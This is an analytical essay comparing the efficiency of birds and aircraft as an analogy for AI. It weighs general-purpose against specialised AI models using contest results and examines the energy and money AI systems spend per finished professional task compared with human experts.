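This table has some of the results, including an aircraft that AI Impacts added later.

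| | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4–3.0 | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065–0.36 | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.022–0.061 | 0.080–0.18 |
| *Gossamer Albatross* | 0.19–0.46 | 2–4.6 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (added in 2022) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

In the 2020 comparison, the albatross was the most efficient flyer by mass times distance per unit of energy, scoring roughly two to eight times as high as the 747, the best machine. *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, summed them up as "Evolution mostly won." But the ranking depends heavily on the metric. The 747 beats the monarch butterfly on mass times distance, but the butterfly flies about 170 million times as far on the same energy, largely because it weighs less than a gram.

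Kokotajlo cites these figures to show that aeroplanes did not need anything like the energy efficiency of birds. A modern airliner falls that far short only when efficiency is measured as distance per joule. The Wright Flyer supports his point better, because it flew despite being much less efficient than an albatross on both metrics. On mass times distance, its middle estimate is about a fiftieth of the albatross's. The 747 scores about fifteen times as high as the Flyer on that measure, so much of the inefficiency of early aircraft was temporary.

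AI Impacts calls its comparison weak evidence about the best that engineers or evolution could do. Its researchers chose the cases informally, and included some of the aircraft "for reasons that are now obscure". The flyers also weren't optimized purely to score well. The paramotor, a fan that a paraglider pilot wears on their back, was competing for a record open only to paramotors, and an albatross's body has to do much besides fly. Some of the measurements are also rough. According to *Flights of wonder*, researchers have sometimes estimated how monarch butterflies fly by weighting dead ones with plasticine and throwing them across a room.

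### Why the Zephyr's score is debatable

AI Impacts (2020) reversed its conclusion on mass times distance per joule in an October 2022 update, after adding the Airbus Zephyr S, an uncrewed solar-powered aircraft that weighs about 75 kg. The Zephyr achieved 111.7 kg·m/J, roughly 40 to 80 times the albatross's figure. The monarch still led on distance per joule, by a factor of about 200.

AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) explains where the figure comes from. The aircraft carries 24 kg of batteries that store 435 watt-hours per kilogram, so a full charge is about 37,600 kJ. It flew 56,000 km. Dividing the distance by the charge gives 1,490 m/kJ, and multiplying by the aircraft's mass of 75 kg gives 111.7 kg·m/J.

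The Zephyr's solar panels power it by day and recharge its batteries for the night, but the calculation divides the 56,000 km it flew over many weeks by the energy in a single charge. If the aircraft had stayed up twice as long, its score would have doubled without any improvement in efficiency. By contrast, Fernandez's figure for the albatross includes all the energy the bird uses in flight.

AI Impacts gives the length of the 56,000 km flight as 26 days, but this seems to be the Zephyr's earlier record. Airbus (2018) reported that the aircraft's maiden flight that summer lasted three minutes short of 26 days. AI Impacts also quotes a US Army statement that gives 1,500 flight hours, or about 62 days, for the 56,000 km flight. If the Zephyr used one full charge a night, its score falls to roughly 1.8 kg·m/J, inside the albatross's range. The score would be higher if the batteries never fully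 drained, and lower if it also counted the sunlight that powered the motors by day.

Albatrosses can draw on both wind and waves to soar, as Maywar, Phillips and colleagues note in *Differential impacts of wind and waves on albatross flight performance*. AI Impacts' table leaves out both, so AI Impacts could argue that it should also leave out the sunlight that powers the Zephyr. But recharging a battery is more like eating than like soaring, and Fernandez does count the energy that albatrosses get from food.

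If the score of 111.7 were right, flight would be a precedent for engineers eventually beating nature on efficiency as well as output, and the argument would not depend on scale to make up for waste. The 747 illustrates premises 2 and 3 better, because it is less efficient than an albatross on both metrics.

### Efficiency and load carried per hour

Suppose an albatross brings 1 kg of fish to its chick, and a 747 carries 100 tonnes of freight at 900 km/h. The other figures follow from the measurements by Fernandez and AI Impacts.

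| In one hour | Albatross | Boeing 747-400 |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 1 kg | 100,000 kg |
| Distance | 43 km | 900 km |
| Load × distance | 43 kg·km | 90 million kg·km |
| Energy used | 180 kJ | 430 million kJ |
| Load × distance per joule | 0.24 kg·m/J | 0.21 kg·m/J |

The 747 uses about 2.4 million times as much energy per hour as the albatross and does about 2.1 million times as much carrying. Its total output is higher because its advantage in resources is far greater than the albatross's advantage in efficiency, as the argument's inequality requires.

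The size of the albatross's advantage over the 747 depends on whether the flyer's own weight counts as part of what it moves. AI Impacts counts it, and by that measure the albatross is between three and four times as efficient. But customers pay only for the freight, and if only the load counts, the two are nearly equal, because freight makes up a larger share of the 747's weight than fish does of the bird's. An albatross that could carry 2 kg would be more than twice as efficient as the 747 by this second measure, though its load would still be tiny compared with the 747's.

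About 2.1 million albatrosses would match the 747's work each hour while using roughly an eighth less energy. But they would take nearly ten days to cover 10,000 km, which the aircraft does in about eleven hours, and no number of them could carry a car engine, because it can't be split into 1 kg loads. The 747 is useful largely because it puts all of its power into one machine. Premise 3 is that people can both add resources and copy a trained model, and copying a model is more like adding birds to the flock. The aircraft example therefore supports giving more resources to a single system better than it supports running many copies of it.

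### Differences between flight and paid work

An airline can measure much of its output in tonnes and kilometres. The work of a nurse or a contract lawyer has no such unit, and adding up the output of different occupations requires choosing prices or some other weights. Even for flight, tonnes and kilometres don't capture every ability. AI Impacts lists turning, hovering, take-off and landing among the abilities it could have measured but did not, and a bird might well beat any airliner on several of these.

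Aircraft also depend on people to supply fuel, run airports and do maintenance, and the table counts only the energy aircraft use in the air. An albatross finds its own food, heals many of its own injuries and raises its own replacement. Brooks notes in *An Analogy For The State Of AI* that most flying vehicles still had a human pilot on board more than a century after the Wright brothers. Aircraft carry more than birds do as part of a system that includes pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. Flight is therefore a good precedent for machines that produce enormous output with people's help, but a weaker one for AGI as OpenAI defines it, because that definition requires systems to be highly autonomous.

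Brooks, a roboticist, uses the same analogy to reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Kokotajlo. He agrees that deep learning, the method behind today's neural networks, was like building an engine light and powerful enough for flight, and he expects AI to transform the economy as aviation did. But he compares achieving human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon. Better aircraft will never get there because they need air, and reaching it took rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then found an analogy to fit them. Neither his version nor Kokotajlo's shows whether human-level AI requires different principles, like reaching the Moon, or only improvements to current methods, like flying higher.

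Another reader of Kokotajlo's essay pointed out that flight has evolved several times, in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once. Flight may therefore be an easier problem. But repeated evolution is only a rough guide to what engineers will find easy, and many paid tasks do not need all of human intelligence.

### Many specialised aircraft

Flight supports the idea that scale can outweigh inefficiency, but it gives little support to the idea that one machine can do better than people across a wide range of work, because every aircraft in the comparison is specialised. The Zephyr can stay up for two months but weighs less than many adults. The 747 carries freight across oceans but cannot hover, and neither aircraft can catch fish as some birds do.

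In 2011, a commenter on an online forum objected to the claim that aircraft are faster than birds and carry freight better. People had built "expert flight systems" but no general ones, the commenter wrote, and even with a perfect copy of a dragonfly's body we would not know how to make it fly like a dragonfly. When asked for figures on energy efficiency, the commenter instead answered that a harpy eagle can lift more than three-quarters of its own weight, while a 747 freighter can take off at almost double its empty weight. The aircraft's lead is small relative to its weight, particularly since part of its load is fuel. This is a good answer to somebody who thinks aircraft are better than birds in every way, but customers pay for the number of tonnes moved, whatever the aircraft itself weighs.

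Aircraft do most of the flying that people pay for, even though they are specialised. Birds can do many things in the air that no aircraft can, but customers spend most of their money on the few things that aircraft do better, such as carrying freight and passengers. It would be harder for specialised AI systems to outperform humans across paid work, because people earn money from thousands of different tasks. A set of AI systems as specialised as aircraft would have to include a strong one for nearly every task.

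## Whether general-purpose AI does worse than specialised AI

A general-purpose system could replace many specialised ones if covering so many tasks does not make it much worse at each. There are some specific reasons to expect breadth to make neural networks worse at individual tasks, as premise 2 says, but also reasons to expect it to make them better.

### How breadth can cost performance

A neural network stores everything it learns in a fixed number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If two tasks need different values for the same parameters, improving the network at one can make it worse at the other.

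Suppose a model has one parameter, its prediction of how many days a customer will take to pay an invoice. French customers take 20 days on average and German customers take 30. If a developer trains the model only on French invoices, the parameter ends up at 20. If she trains it on equal numbers of French and German invoices, each French example tends to pull the parameter down and each German one tends to pull it up, until it settles at 25, where the pulls cancel out. The prediction is then five days away from the average in both countries.

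Training a model on one task can make it worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on this effect in their case for specialised AI. They write that tasks can compete for a model's capacity or impose "conflicting gradients", meaning that they require opposing adjustments to the model.

A second parameter would remove the conflict, because the model could then store one number for each country. Large networks have billions of parameters, so the problem arises mainly when a network has to learn many dissimilar tasks relative to its size. But extra parameters require more computation. An ordinary "dense" network uses every parameter in every calculation, so a question about a French invoice also uses the parameters that store contract law and poetry. If a model with 500 billion parameters checks invoices that a model with 5 billion could check equally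 well, it does about a hundred times as much calculation as necessary.

### How breadth can help

Now suppose the developer wants to predict when Belgian customers will pay. They take 22 days on average, but individual customers typically differ from that by about 8 days. She has only four Belgian invoices. The error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if she averages the four, her estimate will typically be off by 8/√4 = 4 days. She would do better to use the French figure of 20 days, which is off by only 2. This is positive transfer, where learning one task helps with another.

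Her own estimate becomes the better choice once she has more than 16 Belgian invoices, because 8/√16 = 2. With 100, it is typically off by only 0.8 days. So borrowing from a related task helps most when data is scarce, and a specialist with plenty of data can outperform a generalist. The developer could also start from the French figure and adjust it as Belgian invoices arrive. AI developers do roughly this in fine-tuning, when they train a general model further on a narrower set of examples.

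Training on other tasks can also prepare a system for rare events. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the example of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. A driving system that has learned about people only from roads may not predict what the child will do next.

Finally, developers can spread the cost of a general system over many kinds of task. If a system costs $1 billion to train and people use it for 2,000 kinds of task, each kind has to cover only $500,000 on average. Many tasks would never attract enough customers to pay for a specialised system.

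### The case for many specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that limited resources lead to specialisation in nature, in markets and in AI. An organism that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one. Firms that serve customers too poorly go out of business, and the researchers expect customers to likewise abandon AI models that are too costly or inaccurate. But customers also value having one supplier for many jobs, so competition does not always favour specialists.

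They also argue that planning is easier for a specialised system. In the worst case, the number of possible plans grows so fast that no computer can search them all, but a system that deals with only one kind of environment can avoid many of those cases. This is a reason to expect a general planner to need a lot of computation, though the worst case is weak evidence of how hard ordinary office work is.

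In their best-known example, the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. They predict that a system asked to do both will not match a protein specialist at proteins unless it specialises internally, for example by having separate parts for separate tasks. That exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a single system did match the specialist, they could say it must have specialised internally. Engineers can still use the prediction when designing a general system, but it gives buyers no reason to avoid one.

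Drexler reached a similar view by considering how engineers build things. He proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a large collection of systems that each do particular tasks, including developing new services. In a 2018 talk at the EA Global conference, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI". The collection would be general, even if no single system in it were.

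Drexler argued that developers make broad systems by combining narrower ones. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers would need parts for vision, planning, speech recognition and conversation. He thought it implausible that the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving was to train one undifferentiated system by reinforcement learning, which has a system try things and strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers could train and test each part thoroughly and then use it in many products.

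Language models have since weakened part of this argument. One model can now translate, summarise, converse and write programs, tasks that Drexler's picture would suggest giving to separate services. His point about driving and conversation has held up better, because those tasks have much less in common than translating and summarising do. Drexler also notes that a specialised service can benefit from broad knowledge, as when knowing a lot about the world makes a translation system better at its one task.

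### The case for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, "by a large margin". He describes a repeated pattern: researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a program, which helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who instead scale up search and learning, because computation keeps getting cheaper.

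Many computer-chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In the 1970s, DARPA, a US military research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods that used less of this knowledge and more computation.

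Sutton's essay is about methods, so it doesn't show that general systems beat specialised ones. The machine that beat Kasparov used a general method, search, but it ran on special hardware and could play only chess. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but its developers trained a separate network for each game.

Goldfeder and colleagues therefore accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They expect engineers to need ever less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. The lesson mainly counts against specialised systems whose advantage comes from hand-designed procedures.

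### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialist of this kind with general models. OpenAI's researchers built the specialist, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. They started from o1, a general model they had trained to reason at length before answering, then gave it more training on programming problems and added a contest procedure. The procedure split each problem into its subtasks, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, ran them on test inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit for each problem, the same limit as human contestants.

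On CodeForces, a contest website that rates competitors, o1 scored 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the contest procedure raised it to 2214. Then o3, a later general model, scored 2724 without any hand-designed procedure. At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. On the same problems, o3 later scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The researchers generated only about 1,000 candidate solutions per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation.

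This fits Sutton's pattern, but the comparison was unequal. The specialised model, o1-ioi, beat the general model it was made from but lost to o3, which came later and had more reinforcement learning. The version of o3 that attempted the olympiad problems also had newer training data. A version of o3 with a contest procedure designed for it might have done better still.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA have since taken two newer general models, Nemotron-3-Nano and the much larger Nemotron-3-Ultra, and trained them further on contest problems (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). They tested the models on three sets of problems kept out of this training: the 2025 IOI, the 2025 finals of a university contest called the ICPC, and a benchmark called LiveCodeBench Pro. The table below shows the scores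 for a single attempt, as the percentage of available points for the IOI and the percentage of problems solved for the other two.

| | IOI 2025 | ICPC 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| Nano, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Ultra, general | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| Ultra, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

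Specialising helped both Nano and Ultra, but it helped Nano, the smaller model, far more. Specialised Nano beat the general version of Ultra on the IOI problems, although Ultra has about 18 times as many parameters, and scored slightly lower than it on the other two tests. GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer, beat both versions of Nano and Ultra on every test. So a specialised model may well beat the general version it was trained from and still lose to a better general model. All three tests measure programming, so they cannot show whether the extra training made Nano or Ultra worse at anything else.

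Ficek and colleagues then built a contest system around a specialised version of Ultra and ran it live during the 2026 IOI. The system generated 200 candidate programs for each problem, submitted ten varied ones, and used their scores to write better programs. It repeated this for five rounds, with 1,000 candidates in the last. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The run was unofficial, and the organisers did not supervise it. The system used up to 760 high-end processors, and Ficek and colleagues say that it and the contestants did not compete with equal resources. They did not enter GLM-5.2 with the same procedure, so the result does not show that the system needed a specialised model.

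An earlier result gives some reason to doubt that it did. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports a gold-medal score at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a general model, using a specialised procedure that generated many programs and chose among them. In the tests by Ficek and colleagues, a single attempt by that model earned only 40.7% of the points, or about 244 out of 600, and gold required 438.3.

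### Mathematical olympiads

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialised systems led at first. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, designed for mathematical proofs and geometry, solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. A year later, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that both scored 35 out of 42.

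In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and RedNote, announced that their AI systems had got perfect scores on the mathematics olympiad's problems. According to Infostart's *Az AI megnyerte a matematikai diákolimpiát* (2026), the companies said their systems received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit answers by a deadline. RedNote added that nobody intervened during its test and that the olympiad's organisers marked the solutions. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

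The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores for four more systems, including general models from OpenAI and Anthropic and a system from Axiom Math, a mathematics start-up. As Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out, AI agents rather than the organisers marked those solutions, so the scores are less reliable.

These results show that general models overtook the specialists of 2024, but not that generality was the reason. The systems attempted different problems, and the later ones benefited from one or two more years of research. Several systems got full marks in 2026, so the contest can no longer show which kind of system is better.

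### Chess and protein folding

Chess gives specialised AI about as large an advantage as any task could. A chess engine uses nearly all of its computation to examine moves, whereas a language model working alone has to write out its analysis in words. If the engine examines a million positions in the time the language model takes to describe one, the language model has to choose its positions extraordinarily well to compete.

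But Goldfeder and colleagues remark that writing a chess engine that beats the best humans is not particularly difficult. A general model that can write programs could write such an engine or use an existing one, so a customer who wanted good chess moves could still ask the general model. This weakens the practical case for a separate, specialised chess system.

Goldfeder and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes far more accurately than earlier methods did. Its developers designed both the network and its training for this one task. AlphaFold is good evidence that specialising can produce very large gains, but weaker evidence that a general system would do worse, because the paper does not compare it with a general model given the same proteins and a similar training budget.

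### Systems that are both general and specialised

Many AI systems now combine breadth with specialisation. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into blocks called experts. For each fragment of text, a small component called a router scores the experts, and only the few with the highest scores are used. Nemotron-3-Ultra has 550 billion parameters but uses 55 billion for each fragment, and Nemotron-3-Nano uses 3 billion of its 30 billion.

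This reduces both disadvantages of breadth. Each query uses about a tenth of the network, and dissimilar tasks can use different parameters, much as the payment model could store separate numbers for France and Germany. The owner still needs enough memory to hold all the experts. Goldfeder and colleagues describe such models as only seemingly general, because they perform best through internal specialisation. But the division of labour develops during training, so nobody has to assign law to one expert and poetry to another, and the customer can use one system for many kinds of task.

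Specialised Nano got most of its skill from a general model. Ficek and colleagues made it largely by distillation, which means training one model, usually a smaller one, on another's outputs. They had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write out 1.2 million worked solutions to contest problems, and trained Nano to produce similar ones. This raised Nano's IOI score from 21.7% to 46.7%. When they skipped this step and used only reinforcement learning, the score rose to just 24.9% after 30 training steps.

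The choice of teacher mattered too. Specialised Ultra scored 50.7% on the IOI problems after learning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 59.4% after learning from GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0%. Distilled models can outscore their teachers, though. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Nano scored 71.6% after a little reinforcement learning, slightly ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 69.5%.

A general system can also write specialised software for a task. When o3 wrote a fast program whose answers were hard to check, it often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. People had designed the checking procedure that o1-ioi used, but o3 learned a similar one by itself. In *A New Framework for Machine Intelligence*, Torres Montoya (2018) argued that a general system can beat a narrow one only by creating "another, better, narrow solution". "Only" is probably too strong, but o3's checking programs are a good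 example of his point.

Other general systems use software that people have already written. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that reasons about mathematics in ordinary language and then writes the proof in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify. Lean can confirm that the proof is correct, but not that it proves what the question asked. For example, a proof that covered only positive numbers could pass even if the question was about all numbers. For the 2026 IMO problems, the system therefore also used an AI judge to compare the formal proof with the original question and the informal reasoning. The language model does the translating and comparing that Lean cannot do, and checking the proof in Lean provides more certainty than a language model could alone.

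### When each kind of system does better

Specialised AI is most likely to outperform general-purpose AI when a task stays the same for years, comes with plenty of data and has a clear measure of success. Chess and protein folding meet all three conditions. A general system has the advantage when examples are scarce, when the work keeps changing, or when one job mixes many tasks, as an office manager's does. A high volume of work also favours specialised systems, because it spreads out the cost of developing them.

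Suppose a general system checks invoices for $1.00 each, and a specialised checker costs $1 million to develop and $0.05 per invoice to run. The specialised checker saves $0.95 per invoice, so it pays for itself after about 1.05 million invoices. A firm that handles 300,000 a year would need three and a half years to recover the cost, and would lose money if a change in the tax rules made the checker obsolete after two. If the firm could instead distil a general model into a small checker for $50,000, it would recover the cost in about nine weeks. Cheap distillation makes specialised systems worthwhile for many more tasks, but those systems depend on a good general model.

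A general-purpose system can do worse than a specialised one and still support the claim about paid work, as long as it outperforms the people who do the task. Its breadth becomes a problem only at tasks where it does worse than people and a specialised system would do better than them. AI could still outperform people at those tasks, but only if someone found it worthwhile to build the specialised system.

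## Energy and money used per finished task

Premise 2 can also mean that AI uses more energy or money on a task than professionals do. Few experiments have both tested AI on paid work and measured its energy use. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) recorded the energy, money and time that AI systems used on office tasks, and compared the results with the work of human experts whose hours they also knew.

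### The Joules-to-GDP experiment

The researchers gave five AI models 220 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. The tasks cover 44 occupations and include designing mechanical parts and planning a factory's schedule. For each task, the researchers had a version that an expert had finished without AI and a record of how long it took. Anyone can download the five models, so the researchers could run them on hardware they controlled and measure the power used by the processors and memory. They ran 20 tasks at once and divided the power at each moment among the tasks still running.

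Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then compared each result with the expert's, without labels showing which was which. If it rated the AI's work at least as good, the researchers credited the AI with the hours the expert had spent, valued at the median wage for that occupation. Otherwise, they credited nothing but still counted the energy and money used. They weighted the averages by each sector's share of GDP and each occupation's employment.

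| Average per task | Energy (MJ) | Cost | Minutes | Value of successful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 0.430 | $1.92 | 22.7 | $74.19 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.516 | $4.12 | 51.0 | $67.81 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.097 | $0.86 | 7.7 | $41.38 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.137 | $1.98 | 22.2 | $39.73 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.103 | $1.12 | 15.3 | $35.88 |

GLM 5.2 did the most valuable work and saved an average of 1.64 expert hours per task. Gemma 4 31B saved about two-thirds as much time with less than a quarter of the energy. A megajoule (MJ) is a million joules, and 0.430 MJ would run a laptop for about four hours. The costs are based on published prices for renting the hardware.

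The judging is the weakest part of the experiment. Human experts reviewed 32 of GLM 5.2's results and reached the same verdict as the AI judge on 23 of them, or 72%. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 55% to 84%, and two judges choosing verdicts at random would agree about half the time. When GLM 5.2 did the same task twice, the AI judge gave both attempts the same verdict 78% of the time.

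### Comparison with a brain and a body

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and a whole body about 100 watts, or roughly 2,000 kilocalories a day. In 1.64 hours, the brain uses about 0.12 MJ and the whole body about 0.59 MJ. GLM 5.2's 0.430 MJ falls between the two, so it is less efficient than a person if only the brain is counted, but more efficient if the whole body is.

The figure of 1.64 hours is slightly unsuitable for this comparison because it counts every failure as zero hours saved and already has the AI's time subtracted. The researchers' results for 13 groups of occupations allow a better one. Using their weighting of the groups, GLM 5.2 succeeded at about 58% of tasks, and those tasks had taken the experts about 3.2 hours each. It therefore used 0.430 ÷ 0.58 = 0.74 MJ per success. In 3.2 hours, an expert's brain uses 0.23 MJ and her body 1.15 MJ, so GLM 5.2 used about three times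 as much energy as the brain and about two-thirds as much as the body.

Repeating the calculation for each group shows that GLM 5.2 used more energy per success than the expert's brain in all 13, but less than the expert's whole body in nine. In factory supervision, where experts had spent nine hours on each task at which GLM 5.2 succeeded, it used 1.4 MJ per success, compared with 3.3 MJ for the expert's body. In healthcare it succeeded at only 28% of tasks, so each success took 1.6 MJ, compared with 1.1 MJ for the expert's body. The expert's body also used less energy in legal work, sales and office administration. Some groups contain only five tasks, so one or two different verdicts could change their results.

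Dividing by the success rate is somewhat unfair to the AI because the expert's work sets the standard, so she succeeds every time by definition. A second expert would presumably lose some of the comparisons too. The result for the whole body also holds even with a fair amount of error by the judge. If the hours per success stayed the same, GLM 5.2's success rate would have to fall below about 37% before the model used more energy than the expert's body.

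The other systems can be compared by how much expert time they save per megajoule. One megajoule powers a human brain for 13.9 hours or a whole body for 2.8 hours.

| | Expert hours per megajoule |
|---|---|
| *Human brain at 20 W* | *13.9* |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one B200 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B on eight H100s | 10.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B on eight H100s | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one H100 | 7.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B on eight H100s | 6.4 |
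| GLM 5.2 on eight H200s | 3.8 |
| *Human body at 100 W* | *2.8* |
| Qwen3.6-27B on eight H100s | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B on one MI350X | 1.3 |

The B200, H100, H200 and MI350X are AI processors. Qwen3.6-27B is nearly as energy-efficient as the human brain on one of them and less efficient than the whole human body on another. Eight H100s finished the model's tasks only 22% sooner than one H100 but used more than three times the energy, for work of nearly the same value. Efficiency therefore depends on the whole system, including the hardware, and an owner who wants results sooner may choose a less efficient setup.

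None of the systems beats the brain, but two come within about 25% of it. The table covers only open models, because outsiders cannot meter the hardware that runs closed models such as Claude.

### Experts who use AI

Many professionals now use AI themselves, so Zeinali and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second group of experts, who had worked with Claude models. These experts took about 23% less time on average than those working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched their work only about half as often. The value GLM 5.2 produced per joule, after subtracting its running costs, was 70% lower than in the first comparison. A little over half of that drop came from the higher standard of the experts' work, and the rest came from their shorter hours.

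GLM 5.2 saved these experts only 1.3 hours per megajoule, less than half of what the body achieves. That would reverse the result for the whole body, but nobody measured the energy Claude used while helping the experts. The comparison does show that the human standard rises as people adopt AI, so an AI system has to improve to keep its lead.

### Cooling, training, upbringing and review

The researchers metered the processors and memory but not the data centre's cooling or its losses in supplying power. Cooling and power supply support the processors much as the heart and lungs support the brain, so the fairest comparisons are between the processors and the brain, or between the whole data centre and the whole body. GLM 5.2's processors use three times as much energy per task as the brain. The whole data centre uses less than the whole body as long as everything unmetered adds less than about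 55% to the model's metered energy use.

The expert also uses a laptop. At 30 watts, it consumes 0.35 MJ in 3.2 hours, 1.5 times as much as her brain. Together they use 0.58 MJ, which is much closer to GLM 5.2's 0.74 MJ than her brain's use alone.

Including the energy used in training could change the answer completely. If training a model took 100 million MJ, it would add 0.1 MJ per task over a billion tasks, but 10 MJ per task over ten million, which is far more than any figure above.

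A person's upbringing is the counterpart to a model's training. A body that uses 100 watts consumes about 69,000 MJ in the 22 years before a person starts work. If she then works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years, her upbringing adds about 0.96 MJ to each working hour. That adds 3.1 MJ to a 3.2-hour task, nearly three times what her body uses while she does it. With training and upbringing both included, a widely used model uses much less energy per task than a person.

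Automation does not save this energy. The expert's body still uses 100 watts when a machine drafts the contract, and the energy spent raising her would have been used anyway. Automation may save no more than the 0.35 MJ her laptop would have used, while the AI uses 0.74 MJ of electricity. Counting upbringing helps compare the efficiency of people and machines in principle, but a country planning its electricity supply should treat nearly all of the AI's energy use as extra.

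Human review can also add a lot to the energy used, because the reviewer's body uses energy while she checks the AI's work. If each attempt took about 40 minutes to check, the total per success would rise to 1.15 MJ, cancelling GLM 5.2's energy advantage over the expert's body.

### The cost of a successful task

Money gives a clearer answer. The cost of each success is

(cost of one attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate.

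Excluding the cost of checking its work, GLM 5.2 costs $1.92 ÷ 0.58 = $3.31 per finished task. The experts' time on the same work was worth about $128 per task at $40 an hour, so the AI cost about a fortieth as much. GLM 5.2 is free to download, so its price does not include its developer's training costs, but those could hardly account for a difference this large on a widely used model. Premise 2 is therefore false for the tasks GLM 5.2 can do, if the resource is money.

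If a person earning $40 an hour spends half an hour checking each attempt, the cost per success rises to ($1.92 + $20) ÷ 0.58, or about $38. The person's time makes up more than 90% of that, so making the AI cheaper would hardly reduce it.

A firm also needs someone to do the tasks the AI fails. If the expert does this remaining 42%, and they take her as long as the others, the average cost of a task is $1.92 + $20 + 0.42 × $128, or about $76. The firm still saves about 40%. It would break even if checking cost $72 per task, or 1.8 hours of work. If the alternative is an expert who uses AI, the results imply a break-even checking cost of only about $21.50 per task, or 32 minutes.

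Rerunning the AI helps less than the formula suggests, because an AI that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If each attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 97% of tasks, and the value of the successful work would rise by about two-thirds. When Zeinali and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 four times on each task, the value rose by only 26%, from $74.19 to $93.42, while energy and cost quadrupled. Someone would also have to identify the successful attempt.

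Success rates can be far lower on larger projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test based on projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, messages and other files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on 3% of tasks. It cost more than $31 per attempt, or over $1,000 per complete success, not counting the cost of checking about 33 attempts to find each one. Stronger models tend to miss details that emerge only from combining several sources, and a checker would have to combine the same sources to notice what was missing.

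This was a strict test, and a firm might accept work that met most of the requirements. The Decoder also gives no human score for comparison. $1,000 is not much for a project that takes a team several weeks, but a firm cannot rely on a system that completes one task in 33.

### How cost changes with the length of the task

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated what it costs to have AI do work that would take a person an hour. He used METR's data on the time horizons of AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps by themselves. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of having the model attempt a task of that length by the time the person takes. If a model costs $26 to run on a task that takes a person two hours,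 its hourly cost is $13.

METR's chart shows each model's time horizon growing as spending increases, then levelling off. Ord found that the lowest hourly cost on each curve ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. But these low rates applied only to fairly short tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

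At $350 an hour, each attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task costs $525. Half of the attempts fail, so each success costs $1,050, while a human engineer would charge $180. Ord concluded that time horizons grew partly because of heavier spending, so the gap may keep widening between the longest tasks AI can do in principle and the longest tasks it is worth paying AI to do.

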